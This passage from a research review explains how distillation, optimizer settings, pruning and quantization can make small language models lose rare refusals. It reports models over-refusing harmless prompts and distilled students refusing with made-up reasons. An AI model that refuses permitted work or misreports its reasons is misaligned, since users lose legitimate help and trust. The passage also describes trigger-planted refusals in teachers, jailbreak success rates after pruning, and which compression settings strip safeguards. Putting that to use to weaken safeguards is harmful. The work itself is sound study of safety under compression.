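But most dangerous requests have something in common, and a model can learn a rule that covers them. Gu and colleagues tested two tasks with rules. The first was to calculate the slope of a line between two points. A typical run contained fewer than 5 per cent of the possible problems, yet the model solved 60 per cent of problems drawn from the full range. The second was to find the largest of 30 numbers, a task with 10⁶⁰ possible lists. The examples made up less than one ten-thousandth of the training text, but the 70-million-parameter model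 solved 60 per cent of new lists after seeing fewer than 3,500 different ones.

In the second test, the model needed enough examples of the task as a whole. How often an individual list appeared didn't matter, because almost every list was new to the model. Similarly, a refusal rule could cover a danger that never appears in training if examples of the rule are common enough.

Rules have thresholds too. In both tasks, accuracy stayed near zero until the model or the share of examples was large enough, then jumped, as it did with the biographies. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, capacity that a model uses for rules is unavailable for arbitrary facts, and in their experiments more complex rules could increase the capacity needed to keep the facts.

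In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added tasks of varying frequency and complexity to ordinary training text and trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simpler model that they could analyse exactly, a network of width N keeps the N features with the highest product of frequency and strength. A complex task spreads its value over many features, so a narrow network loses more of it. By this reasoning, a small student model is especially likely to lose refusals that depend on a harmless-looking combination of steps.

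Huang and colleagues also tested what happens between exposures by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then bringing it back in a concentrated batch so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time, then lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it, because they already performed the common tasks well and training on those tasks changed them less. This kind of forgetting could explain how a model can be trained on a biography 3,000 times without storing it. It also means that a small network can fail to learn a rare task that it has the capacity to perform.

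Refusing a request can depend on both a rule and a fact. Suppose someone asks for help obtaining an obscure compound used mainly to make a weapon. To refuse, the student needs a rule against helping to make weapons, which it can learn from many other requests. It must also have stored what the compound is for, which is an arbitrary fact with its own frequency in the training data. A student a tenth of its teacher's size might keep the rule but lose that fact, and so answer the request. It would probably also have stored less about how to use the compound, which limits the harm it could do unless the user supplies the missing details.

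## How optimizers and weight decay treat rare cases

The capacity argument depends on training finding the best use of the student's capacity. If it doesn't, a model can lack a rare behaviour even when it has plenty of room for it. This can happen because of weight decay, a common training setting that Liu, Liu and Gore used to make toy models drop or blur rare features, or because of Adam, the optimizer that most language-model developers use.

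### Weight decay between exposures

At each training step, weight decay shrinks a parameter w slightly before the optimizer adds its update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay, and u is the update the optimizer computes from the gradient. If only one rare kind of input uses the parameter w, u is zero on almost every step, and on those steps weight decay shrinks w.

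For example, suppose η is 0.0004 and λ is 0.1. Each step without a gradient removes 0.004 per cent of w. After 25,000 such steps, w is at 37 per cent of its original value, after 100,000 it is at 1.8 per cent, and after a million it is at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its original value. If the model uses the parameter once in a million steps, anything it learned from one use is gone by the next.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found this shrinkage in released models. OLMoE-1B-7B, which had these settings at its peak learning rate, has 251 tokens whose input vectors have shrunk to almost nothing. The lengths of 250 of these vectors are about 3 × 10⁻¹², as the formula predicts for a token that never appeared in training, given that the learning rate fell over time. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a 364-million-token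 sample of the training data. Fine-tuned and distilled versions of such models inherit the shrunken vectors. These tokens probably never appeared in training, so the finding confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that decay erased anything the model had learned.

A million steps also covers far more than a million inputs, because each step uses a batch. With a batch of 4,096 inputs, a one-in-a-million request comes up about every 244 steps, and the parameter shrinks by only 1 per cent in between. With a batch of 32, the gap is about 31,000 steps and the parameter shrinks by 71 per cent. Shrinkage between exposures is therefore mainly a danger with small batches, or for inputs much rarer than one in a million.

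Training on other data can also overwrite what a model has learned. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) continued training a model that had seen benchmark questions 144 times, using four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the model forget the questions faster. But it always forgot them faster than decay alone would have shrunk its weights, and it forgot them even without decay.

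### Rare tokens under stronger decay

Weight decay can harm rarer cases even when they come up fairly often. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained OpenELM models with 270 million and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, on 25,000 or 75,000 IMDB film reviews. They varied the weight decay from 0 to 2 and measured both the average training loss and a token-balanced loss. The average counts every token in the text equally, so common tokens dominate it. The token-balanced loss averages over the vocabulary, so a token that appears twice counts as much as "the".

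| Weight decay | Average loss (nats) | Token-balanced loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 added 0.017 nats to the average loss but 0.097 to the token-balanced loss. A shortage of capacity can't explain this, because the same model learned the rare tokens well without decay. At 0.1, a common setting for large models, the token-balanced loss rose by only 0.004 nats. The losses are low because the models had nearly memorised the reviews, so these losses are weak evidence of how the models would handle rare words in new text.

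Shrinkage between exposures was probably not the main cause. The learning rate was so low that, even with a decay of 1, a parameter without any gradient would have lost at most about 40 per cent of its size over the whole run. Pinto and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which weight decay is a penalty on large weights, added to the loss. Predicting a token well requires large weights, and for a rare token the penalty can exceed the reduction in loss. The model with the lowest total then ignores every token that appears no more than

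λ_W λ_H N² (V − 1)/V

times in N examples, where V is the size of the vocabulary and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on the output weights and on the features. Doubling both penalties quadruples the number of appearances that a token needs.

This result assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, so there is room for all of them. In knapsack terms, weight decay penalises the use of capacity even when capacity is not scarce. Better optimization wouldn't help, because ignoring the rare tokens is the best solution to the penalised problem. The theory applies only roughly to the experiments, because they used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

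The closest later result comes from *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), which trained networks to add up the labels of three images. Ten unusual images appeared only once each in training. Without weight decay, some networks memorised these images and could use them in new combinations. With a weight decay of 0.5, the training loss rose only slightly, but performance on the new combinations became much worse.

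Turning weight decay off has drawbacks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger decay reduces overfitting and makes a pretrained model easier to adapt to new tasks. The developers of OLMo 2 turned decay off only for the input vectors. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) found that this exemption lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.06 nats in small networks of the same design. But the exempt vectors kept growing, which made a fixed learning rate less and less effective at changing them, and the networks became slower to learn a new vocabulary.

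### Adam's bias against rare tokens

Adam divides each parameter's update by a running root-mean-square of that parameter's past gradients, so parameters with small gradients still learn at a reasonable speed. But *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that this scaling can also lead a model to give rare tokens less probability than their frequency in the data.

Training raises a rare token's score strongly on the few steps when the token appears and lowers it slightly on all the others. Under plain gradient descent, these changes cancel out when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. Adam divides each change by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. This average jumps when the token appears, so the large increase is divided by a large number. The average then fades until the next appearance, so the small decreases are divided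 by smaller and smaller numbers. The decreases therefore outweigh the increase until the token's probability has fallen below its frequency.

The size of the bias depends on how long the running average retains past gradients. An Adam setting called β₂ controls this memory, which lasts about 1/(1 − β₂) steps, or 20 steps at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. With a long memory, the average hardly changes between appearances, so Adam divides the increases and decreases by nearly the same number. Let κ be the number of steps between appearances divided by the length of the memory. For a simplified version of Adam without momentum, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives

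predicted probability / frequency ≈ κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)).

| Steps between appearances | Ratio at β₂ = 0.95 | Ratio at β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 22% | 97.5% |
| 200 | 3% | 95% |

Lowering the learning rate doesn't change these ratios, because it scales increases and decreases by the same factor. Training for longer doesn't help either, because it settles at these probabilities.

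Kar tested this on a small language model, using artificial text with known token probabilities. For tokens expected in fewer than one batch in 20, the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to true probability averaged −2.72 at a β₂ of 0.95, so the model typically gave them about a fifteenth of the right probability. At 0.999, the average was −0.06, or about 6 per cent too low. The model and data were the same in both runs, so capacity can't explain the difference. The formula predicted only −1.60 at the lower setting, probably because tokens that appear at random sometimes have very long gaps between appearances. Adding a weight decay of 0.1 reduced the bias slightly, to −2.25, so decay doesn't always increase the bias for rare tokens.

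The bias matters less with large batches. At a β₂ of 0.95 and 4 million tokens per batch, it would be large only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch, as in some fine-tuning, the threshold is about one in 80,000. Kar has not tested large language models.

Refusals usually begin with common words such as "Sorry", so the bias wouldn't affect them directly. But a parameter that triggers a refusal for one rare danger may follow the same pattern, changing a lot when the danger appears and slightly in the opposite direction on harmless requests. Kar's proof covers only a single adjustable number per token, so it is unclear whether such a parameter would end up too low.

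Adam can also cause forgetting when a developer trains a model further on data that lack some of its old vocabulary. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, point out that every step slightly lowers the scores of the missing tokens. Suppose the gradient is 10⁻⁷ each time. Adam divides it by 10⁻⁷ plus a small constant, ε, which is normally 10⁻⁸, so the parameter still moves by 91 per cent of the learning rate. If ε is 10⁻⁴, it moves by only 0.1 per cent of the learning rate. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. When the new data were English instructions, which use mostly familiar vocabulary, it removed only 6 to 15 per cent. A student trained on ordinary English answers is closer to this case.

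### Why Muon learns rare facts faster

Despite this bias, Adam learns rare cases much faster than plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimizer, is often faster still. It splits the update to a weight matrix into components, each linking one input direction to one output direction, and makes them all the same size.

Suppose one fact makes up 10 per cent of the data and another 0.01 per cent, and that their vectors are at right angles. Their contribution to the update is roughly

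0.1 u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.0001 u₂v₂ᵀ,

where v₁ and v₂ represent the questions and u₁ and u₂ the answers. Plain gradient descent strengthens the common fact 1,000 times as much as the rare one. Muon changes the update to u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, which strengthens both equally. Adam instead evens out the individual numbers in the matrix. This works just as well if the two facts affect different numbers, but where they affect the same ones, the common fact largely determines the direction of the change.

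*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent, Adam and Muon on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. A model with 160 million parameters reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often with all three optimizers. On the rarest people, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. Most of Muon's benefit came from using it on the feed-forward layers and on the attention matrices that carry content between tokens, where earlier research had found that transformers store facts.

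Wang and colleagues also analysed a one-layer memory with a dimension for every fact. Muon learned all the facts almost equally well, while Adam could learn some much worse than others, depending on how the facts' vectors were arranged. The memory had room for every fact, so the difference came entirely from the optimizer.

*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that there is a dimension for every fact. It studies a memory of width d in which a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power α. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a single Muon step stores about d^(1 + 1/(2α)) facts, compared with d^(1/(2α)) for a gradient descent step. If α is 1.5, doubling the width multiplies the number of stored facts by about 2.5 with Muon and about 1.3 with gradient descent.

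But with more steps, both optimizers approach the same storage limit, which grows roughly as d². Muon therefore helps by storing rare facts sooner, which would most benefit a student whose training stops early. The analysis of many steps relies on a simplification, though simulations largely agreed with it. Kim and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW only in a small transformer that had to recall pairs of tokens. The two did about equally well when all tokens were equally common, but AdamW did much worse as token frequencies became more uneven.

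Muon also can't strengthen a fact that is missing from the batch. With a batch of B examples, one step can store only about B^(1/α) facts, or roughly 256 if B is 4,096 and α is 1.5. Because developers usually still train the output layer with Adam, the bias that Kar describes could remain there.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a student model answers a dangerous request even though its training data included the refusal. The developer can train the student for longer, change the optimizer settings, or use a larger student, but should make only one change at a time to see which restores the refusal. The developer also has to test many examples of the dangerous request instead of relying on the average loss.

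| Change | If the refusal returns | If it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | Training had stopped too early | Capacity, weight decay or a biased optimizer could still be the cause |
| Change the optimizer or weight decay | The student had room for the refusal | Other settings might still work |
| Use a larger student | The small one lacked room, or had room but trained badly | Size alone is not enough |

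Changing the optimizer is the most informative of these tests when it succeeds. If a student of the same size learns the refusal from the same data, and does as well as before on everything else, the original student's failure wasn't due to a lack of capacity. The developer could turn off weight decay, raise β₂ to 0.999, or switch to Muon.

Longer training is a less decisive test. If it doesn't help, as in Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, the problem isn't too few steps. It could still be weight decay or Adam's bias rather than limited capacity, because the effects of both can persist however long training lasts.

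A larger student's success doesn't prove that the smaller one had run out of capacity. In the artificial tasks that Huang and colleagues studied, widening narrow networks improved the loss, but training them for up to ten times as long didn't. Wider networks also forget less between exposures, which could explain their success even if the narrow ones had capacity to spare.

A more direct test is to look for a better student of the same size. The developer could take the student that lacks the refusal, teach it the refusal with frequent examples, and then resume training on the original data. If the student keeps the refusal and does no worse on ordinary requests, it had enough capacity and the original training failed to find that solution. If the refusal fades, the developer can repeat the test without weight decay and with a larger β₂. If it still fades, and the student can keep it only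 by getting worse at ordinary requests, limited capacity becomes the more likely explanation.

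## What pruning and quantization remove first

A developer can also make a small model by compressing a finished one. Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes whole layers. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for example as one of 16 possible values (4 bits) instead of one of 65,536 (16 bits). With either method, researchers can compare the same model before and after it loses capacity. If the original refuses a dangerous request and the compressed version answers it, the reason can't be a lack of examples in the original training, because the original had learned to refuse.

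Pruning and quantization test the capacity argument only indirectly, because the argument is about how training allocates capacity to lower the average loss. Many compression methods follow a simpler rule, such as removing the weights closest to zero, and some involve no further training. A behaviour can therefore disappear because it depended on small weights, regardless of how much it reduced the loss.

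### Images that pruned networks get wrong

The early work on this question used image classifiers. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several pruning levels, because any two networks disagree about some images by chance. To prune a network, they removed the smallest weights gradually during training so the remaining weights could adjust.

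An image counted as one of those most affected by pruning if the unpruned networks' most common label for it differed from the pruned networks' most common label, whether or not either label was right.

Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7 to 72.6 per cent. But accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, and the classes that did worse than average lost far more than the others gained. About 10 per cent of the test images counted as affected. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits did less damage, and accuracy changed significantly in 119 to 144 classes.

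Some of these changes are probably due to chance. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear to change by chance, so the 68 classes that changed at 30 per cent pruning are weak evidence of a real effect. The 637 classes are far too many to be due to chance. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly altered accuracy, yet 2,019 images counted as affected, so perhaps two fifths of the 5,136 images affected at 90 per cent pruning would have differed anyway.

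The affected images were hard even for an unpruned network, which classified only 40 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all images. Volunteers who examined a sample judged that 44 per cent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. They also found wrong or inadequate labels on 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others.

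Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms the "long-tail" of less frequent instances. In a set of celebrity photographs, uncommon attributes were over-represented among the affected images. For ImageNet, however, the researchers did not rank the classes by frequency, so the uneven damage across classes could be due to difficulty rather than rarity.

### Rare conditions in medical images

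In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) ranked classes by frequency. One of their two datasets had 78,506 chest X-rays for training, of which 44,625 showed no disease and 88 showed pneumomediastinum (air in the central part of the chest). The other contained photographs of skin lesions. They pruned two kinds of image network with four methods, removing between 5 and 95 per cent of the weights.

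They scored each condition by average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images that show the condition above images that don't. They then recorded how much pruning reduced each condition's score by a fifth. Rarer conditions generally needed less pruning to fall that far, and their scores had dropped more once 95 per cent of the weights were removed. This trend appeared with all four methods, though individual conditions departed from it.

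Two of the methods removed weights from a trained network without retraining it. The other two removed weights before training the sparse network on the medical images, which is closer to training a small student. In both cases, performance fell more on rare conditions. Khalid and colleagues hypothesize that a network builds many redundant representations of a common condition but only a few of a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove something essential to the rare one. This would explain why even random pruning, which ignores what each weight does, showed the same trend.

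Part of the trend may come from the metric, average precision. A network that guesses at random has an average precision roughly equal to the condition's share of the test images, which is about 0.38 for "no finding" and 0.003 for a calcified aorta, the rarest condition in the test set. A network reduced to random guessing therefore loses almost its entire score on the rare condition, but a much smaller fraction on the common one. Also, the rarest condition in training appeared in about one in 900 images, far more often than a one-in-a-million request.

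### Refusals lost to quantization

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested how quantizing the key-value cache affects language models' refusals. This cache holds numbers that a model computes for each earlier token and reuses when it produces later ones. Quantizing the cache saves memory by storing these numbers less precisely, and it leaves the weights, which hold what the model learned in training, unchanged.

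They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals on a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. Its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent, or about 0.03 nats of average loss, so a developer who monitored perplexity alone would probably not have noticed the lost refusals.

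Other models behaved differently, and no single precision was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so the failure would have been obvious. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost only 1.7 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits, although its perplexity rose to 31. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 per cent at 3 bits and 91.8 per cent at 2 bits.

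A model can also lose the ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. When quantized to 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85 per cent of safe prompts, up from 2 per cent, and complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it had refused before.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether good quality scores could justify skipping safety tests after weight quantization. The study covered 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

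| Model and format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The study measures quality with BERTScore, which scores how closely a model's text matches a reference answer. Seven of the nine cases used GPTQ or AWQ, two popular methods of storing weights in 4 bits. Formats that keep about 5 bits or more per weight did much better, and never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points according to the study's main judge, a language model. All nine cases remained after a second language model relabelled 11,470 of the responses.

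### Why refusals can go while quality stays

Xu and colleagues explain their results geometrically. Perplexity depends on the whole space of activations, while refusal depends on a few directions in it. Let α be the average energy (squared size) of the activations along the refusal directions, divided by the average over all directions. If quantization adds the same amount of noise in every direction, then

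signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × overall signal-to-noise ratio.

If α is 0.01, noise 1 per cent as strong as the overall signal would be as strong as the refusal signal. Perplexity would barely change, but the model could no longer read the refusal directions reliably. This would account for the observed gap only if α is between about 0.001 and 0.01.

How a quantizer rounds numbers can make this worse. A simple quantizer uses one evenly spaced grid for all the channels (dimensions) of a layer's cache. At 4 bits, the grid has 15 steps, so if one channel's values span a range of 30, each step is 2 units wide. If a channel that matters for refusal spans a range of only 1, almost all of its values round to the same one or two numbers. With its own grid, that channel would have steps 0.07 units wide and an average squared error about 900 times smaller.

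Finer grids restored most of the lost refusals in some models. When Gemma-2 used a separate grid for each group of 64 channels, the share of refusals it lost at 2 bits fell from 92 to 2.7 per cent, using about 3 per cent more cache memory. The same change hardly helped Qwen-2.5-7B, but keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent, using 7 per cent more memory. Small changes in how bits were allocated restored nearly all the lost refusals in these two models, so a shortage of bits wasn't the main problem. For Mistral-7B, the best fix only halved the loss.

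Weight quantization has another weakness, similar to the problem with average loss described earlier. Many methods choose how to round by minimising reconstruction error, the average squared difference between a layer's original output and its quantized output on some sample text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that this objective does not reward preserving safety training. Their experiments used 128 Wikipedia passages as the sample. Such text contains few if any dangerous requests, so rounding errors that matter only on those requests add almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

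One quantization method adds a term to the objective that pushes the quantized model away from the version before safety training, on the tokens where the two versions differ most. With weights and activations at 4 bits, this raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on a safety test from 57.5 to 60.1, recovering half of the loss from the original 62.6. Perplexity barely changed. In two other models, the gain over the best existing method was less than 1 point. The test measures accuracy on safety questions, so it doesn't directly measure refusals.

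The choice of sample text also matters in pruning. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed half the weights of two Llama chat models with Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the activations it receives on sample text. For the sample text, they used either harmful requests paired with refusals or ordinary instructions with anything about safety filtered out. They then attacked the models by adding text designed to prevent a refusal.

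| Model | Attacks that succeeded before pruning | After pruning with refusals as the sample | After pruning with ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Both pruned versions had the same number of weights left, so the difference came from which weights the method removed. A developer who wants to keep a rare behaviour through pruning could therefore include it in the sample text, if they know what to include.

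### Studies that found little or no loss

Chhabra and Khalili cite more reassuring earlier research, in which quantized models stayed almost as safe as the originals, while pruned models became less safe. They also compared the direction that controls refusal before and after compression. Its cosine similarity to the original (1 means the same direction) was at least 0.99 in quantized models, but between 0.34 and 0.90 in pruned models. They believe this difference explains why quantization is safer.

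However, Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every quantized model tested for it, including those that had lost most of their refusals. A model can evidently keep the direction and still stop refusing. This would happen if quantization weakened the signal along that direction or changed the signal strength that triggers a refusal. Either would be closer to blurring a feature than to dropping it.

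Studies disagree more generally about how quantization affects safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews one study in which moderate quantization made models harder to jailbreak and others in which quantization weakened their safeguards. Another study found that quantization protected models against attacks developed on other models but made them more vulnerable to direct attacks. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or unintentionally strengthen it.

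Differences in method probably account for some of this disagreement. The largest losses in Kadadekar's study occurred in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, whereas Chhabra and Khalili used models with 7 and 8 billion. Language matters too, since Al Hakim and colleagues tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization did more damage outside English. We would expect this from the capacity argument if refusals in Korean and Arabic were rarer in training, but developers may also have trained those refusals less thoroughly to begin with.

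Pruning can make a model refuse more. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes weights because they contribute to unsafe answers. It raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, found that heavy pruning without this aim could also lead models that control household devices to refuse systematically when they should have acted. In their tests, pruned models lost specific details before they lost the general intent. For example, a pruned model might still recognise a request to change the heating but set the wrong temperature.

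### Whether refusals go first

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues compared six abilities, including refusal, in four small language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters (*What Breaks and What Comes Back*, 2026). They deleted between an eighth and a quarter of each model's layers, choosing the ones that changed their input least.

Pruning reduced the share of unsafe prompts that the models refused from 66–97 per cent to 29–51 per cent. The models lost almost all of their ability to do mathematics and function calling, in which a model has to give the exact name and arguments of the program to be run.

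The table shows the fraction of each score that remained, corrected for chance. A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means chance level. The safety score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts a model refuses and the share of harmless prompts it answers.

| Ability | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | SmolLM2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
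| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Knowledge | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Safety | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Following instructions | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

On average, safety was the second least damaged of the six. The order beyond function calling and mathematics is uncertain, because it differed between models and each score has a margin of error of about 0.1 before the correction. But refusal was clearly not the first to degrade in any model.

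This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the abilities it compares also differ in difficulty. One wrong token can ruin a function call or a calculation, but a response counted as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained any of 27 stock phrases, which even a badly damaged model can often produce. The researchers also chose which layers to delete using a sample in which one sixth of the examples came from the safety data, a far larger share than dangerous requests make up in everyday use.

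Dhoka and colleagues then tried to repair the pruned models by briefly training them on the original models' answers. The results for Qwen help distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of examples. The original Qwen refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts, but also 51 per cent of harmless ones. When the repair data contained equal shares of six kinds of example, including safety, the repaired model again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Its overall safety score implies that it also refused nearly all the unsafe ones.

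In another version, an automatic planner chose the mixture and included no safety examples. That model refused only 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones. Both versions had the same layers and the same amount of repair training, so the second model had enough capacity for the missing refusals but lacked the examples that would have restored them.

### What averages hide

The repaired version of the second Qwen model kept 99 per cent of the original's safety score. The original scored 0.73, the average of 0.97 for refusing unsafe prompts and 0.49 for answering harmless ones. The repaired model scored 0.72, the average of 0.50 for refusing unsafe prompts and 0.94 for answering harmless ones. It had stopped refusing almost half of the unsafe prompts, but the average barely changed because it answered many more of the harmless ones.

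Average accuracy over everyday requests can hide a much larger drop on rare ones. If compression makes a model fail every time on a type of request that occurs once in a million, and changes nothing else, its average accuracy falls by only 0.0001 percentage points.

Suppose the model passes a test of 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, but that still allows up to 1,000 failures per million requests. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure, unless the tester used methods that can estimate failure rates too low to measure by random sampling.

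Testers can avoid waiting for rare requests by testing only dangerous ones, as refusal benchmarks do, but the same arithmetic still applies. Dhoka and colleagues used 100 unsafe prompts, so even a perfect score would have shown only that a model fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of similar requests. With the 520 harmful requests that Xu and colleagues used, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent.

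Those limits also apply only to dangers that resemble the ones in the benchmark. Developers include many examples of refusing openly harmful requests in safety training, but they may include few or no examples similar to a request that is dangerous for an unusual reason. Xu and colleagues and Kadadekar therefore measured losses of a well-practised behaviour, and the medical image results suggest that a rarely practised one could suffer more. Researchers could test this by grouping dangerous requests by how often similar ones appeared in safety training, then compressing the model step by step to see which group it stops refusing first.

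## What students inherit from teachers on rare inputs

Unlike a pruned or quantized model, which starts with every behaviour of the original, a distilled student starts without its teacher's special behaviours. It can learn them only from the teacher's outputs on the training prompts. If none of those prompts triggers a rare refusal, the training data contains no example of it. Mansurov and colleagues tested how much of such a refusal the student learns anyway, and compared it with benchmark knowledge, which affects far more of a teacher's outputs.

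They planted the two properties in separate teachers. For benchmark knowledge, they fine-tuned a teacher on questions from GPQA or ARC-Challenge, two science tests. For the refusal, they fine-tuned a teacher on about 1,000 instructions, half of which contained a trigger and had a stock refusal as the answer. The teachers were a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4B Gemma model. Each teacher taught a student of its own size, which started from the weights the teacher had before fine-tuning, and a smaller student, which started from a different model.

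### Four training channels

The students learned through four channels, each pairing a type of text with a type of training target. The text was either 3,000 lists of numbers that the teacher had continued or the teacher's replies to 3,000 everyday questions. The target was either the tokens the teacher sampled or the probabilities it gave to the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The text contained no benchmark questions or examples of the triggered refusal.

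Benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels on average. Sampled replies raised the students' mean GPQA score from 26.3 to 31.1 per cent, and sampled numbers raised it to 29.4. Small students also gained. On ARC-Challenge, the student with 0.6 billion parameters went from 50.0 to 57.3 per cent after training on sampled replies, but scored 49.2 when the replies came from a teacher without benchmark training. The evidence from GPQA is weaker. When this student trained on sampled numbers, it scored 1.5 percentage points higher with the benchmark-trained teacher than with the ordinary one, a difference of three questions out of 198.

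The triggered refusal mostly did not transfer from teachers to students. The table shows how often each student refused when the prompt contained a trigger made of common words. The teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent of these prompts.

| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, sampled | Numbers, probabilities | Replies, sampled | Replies, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B (teacher's size) | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 3% | 69% |
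| Qwen 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma 4B (teacher's size) | 1.5% | 2% | 2% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

Students that inherited the refusal always worded it differently from the teacher's stock sentence, and some added a made-up reason. One student refused to write a database query because it contained "BadMagic", which the student described as invalid syntax. Mansurov and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 98 per cent of a sample of 50.

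### Missing coverage without a shortage of capacity

The same-size students show that a student can fail to learn a behaviour even when it has enough capacity for it. After training on sampled replies, they refused almost no triggered prompts, although each has the same architecture as a teacher that refuses nearly all of them. A larger student trained on the same replies would probably also have failed to learn to refuse them.

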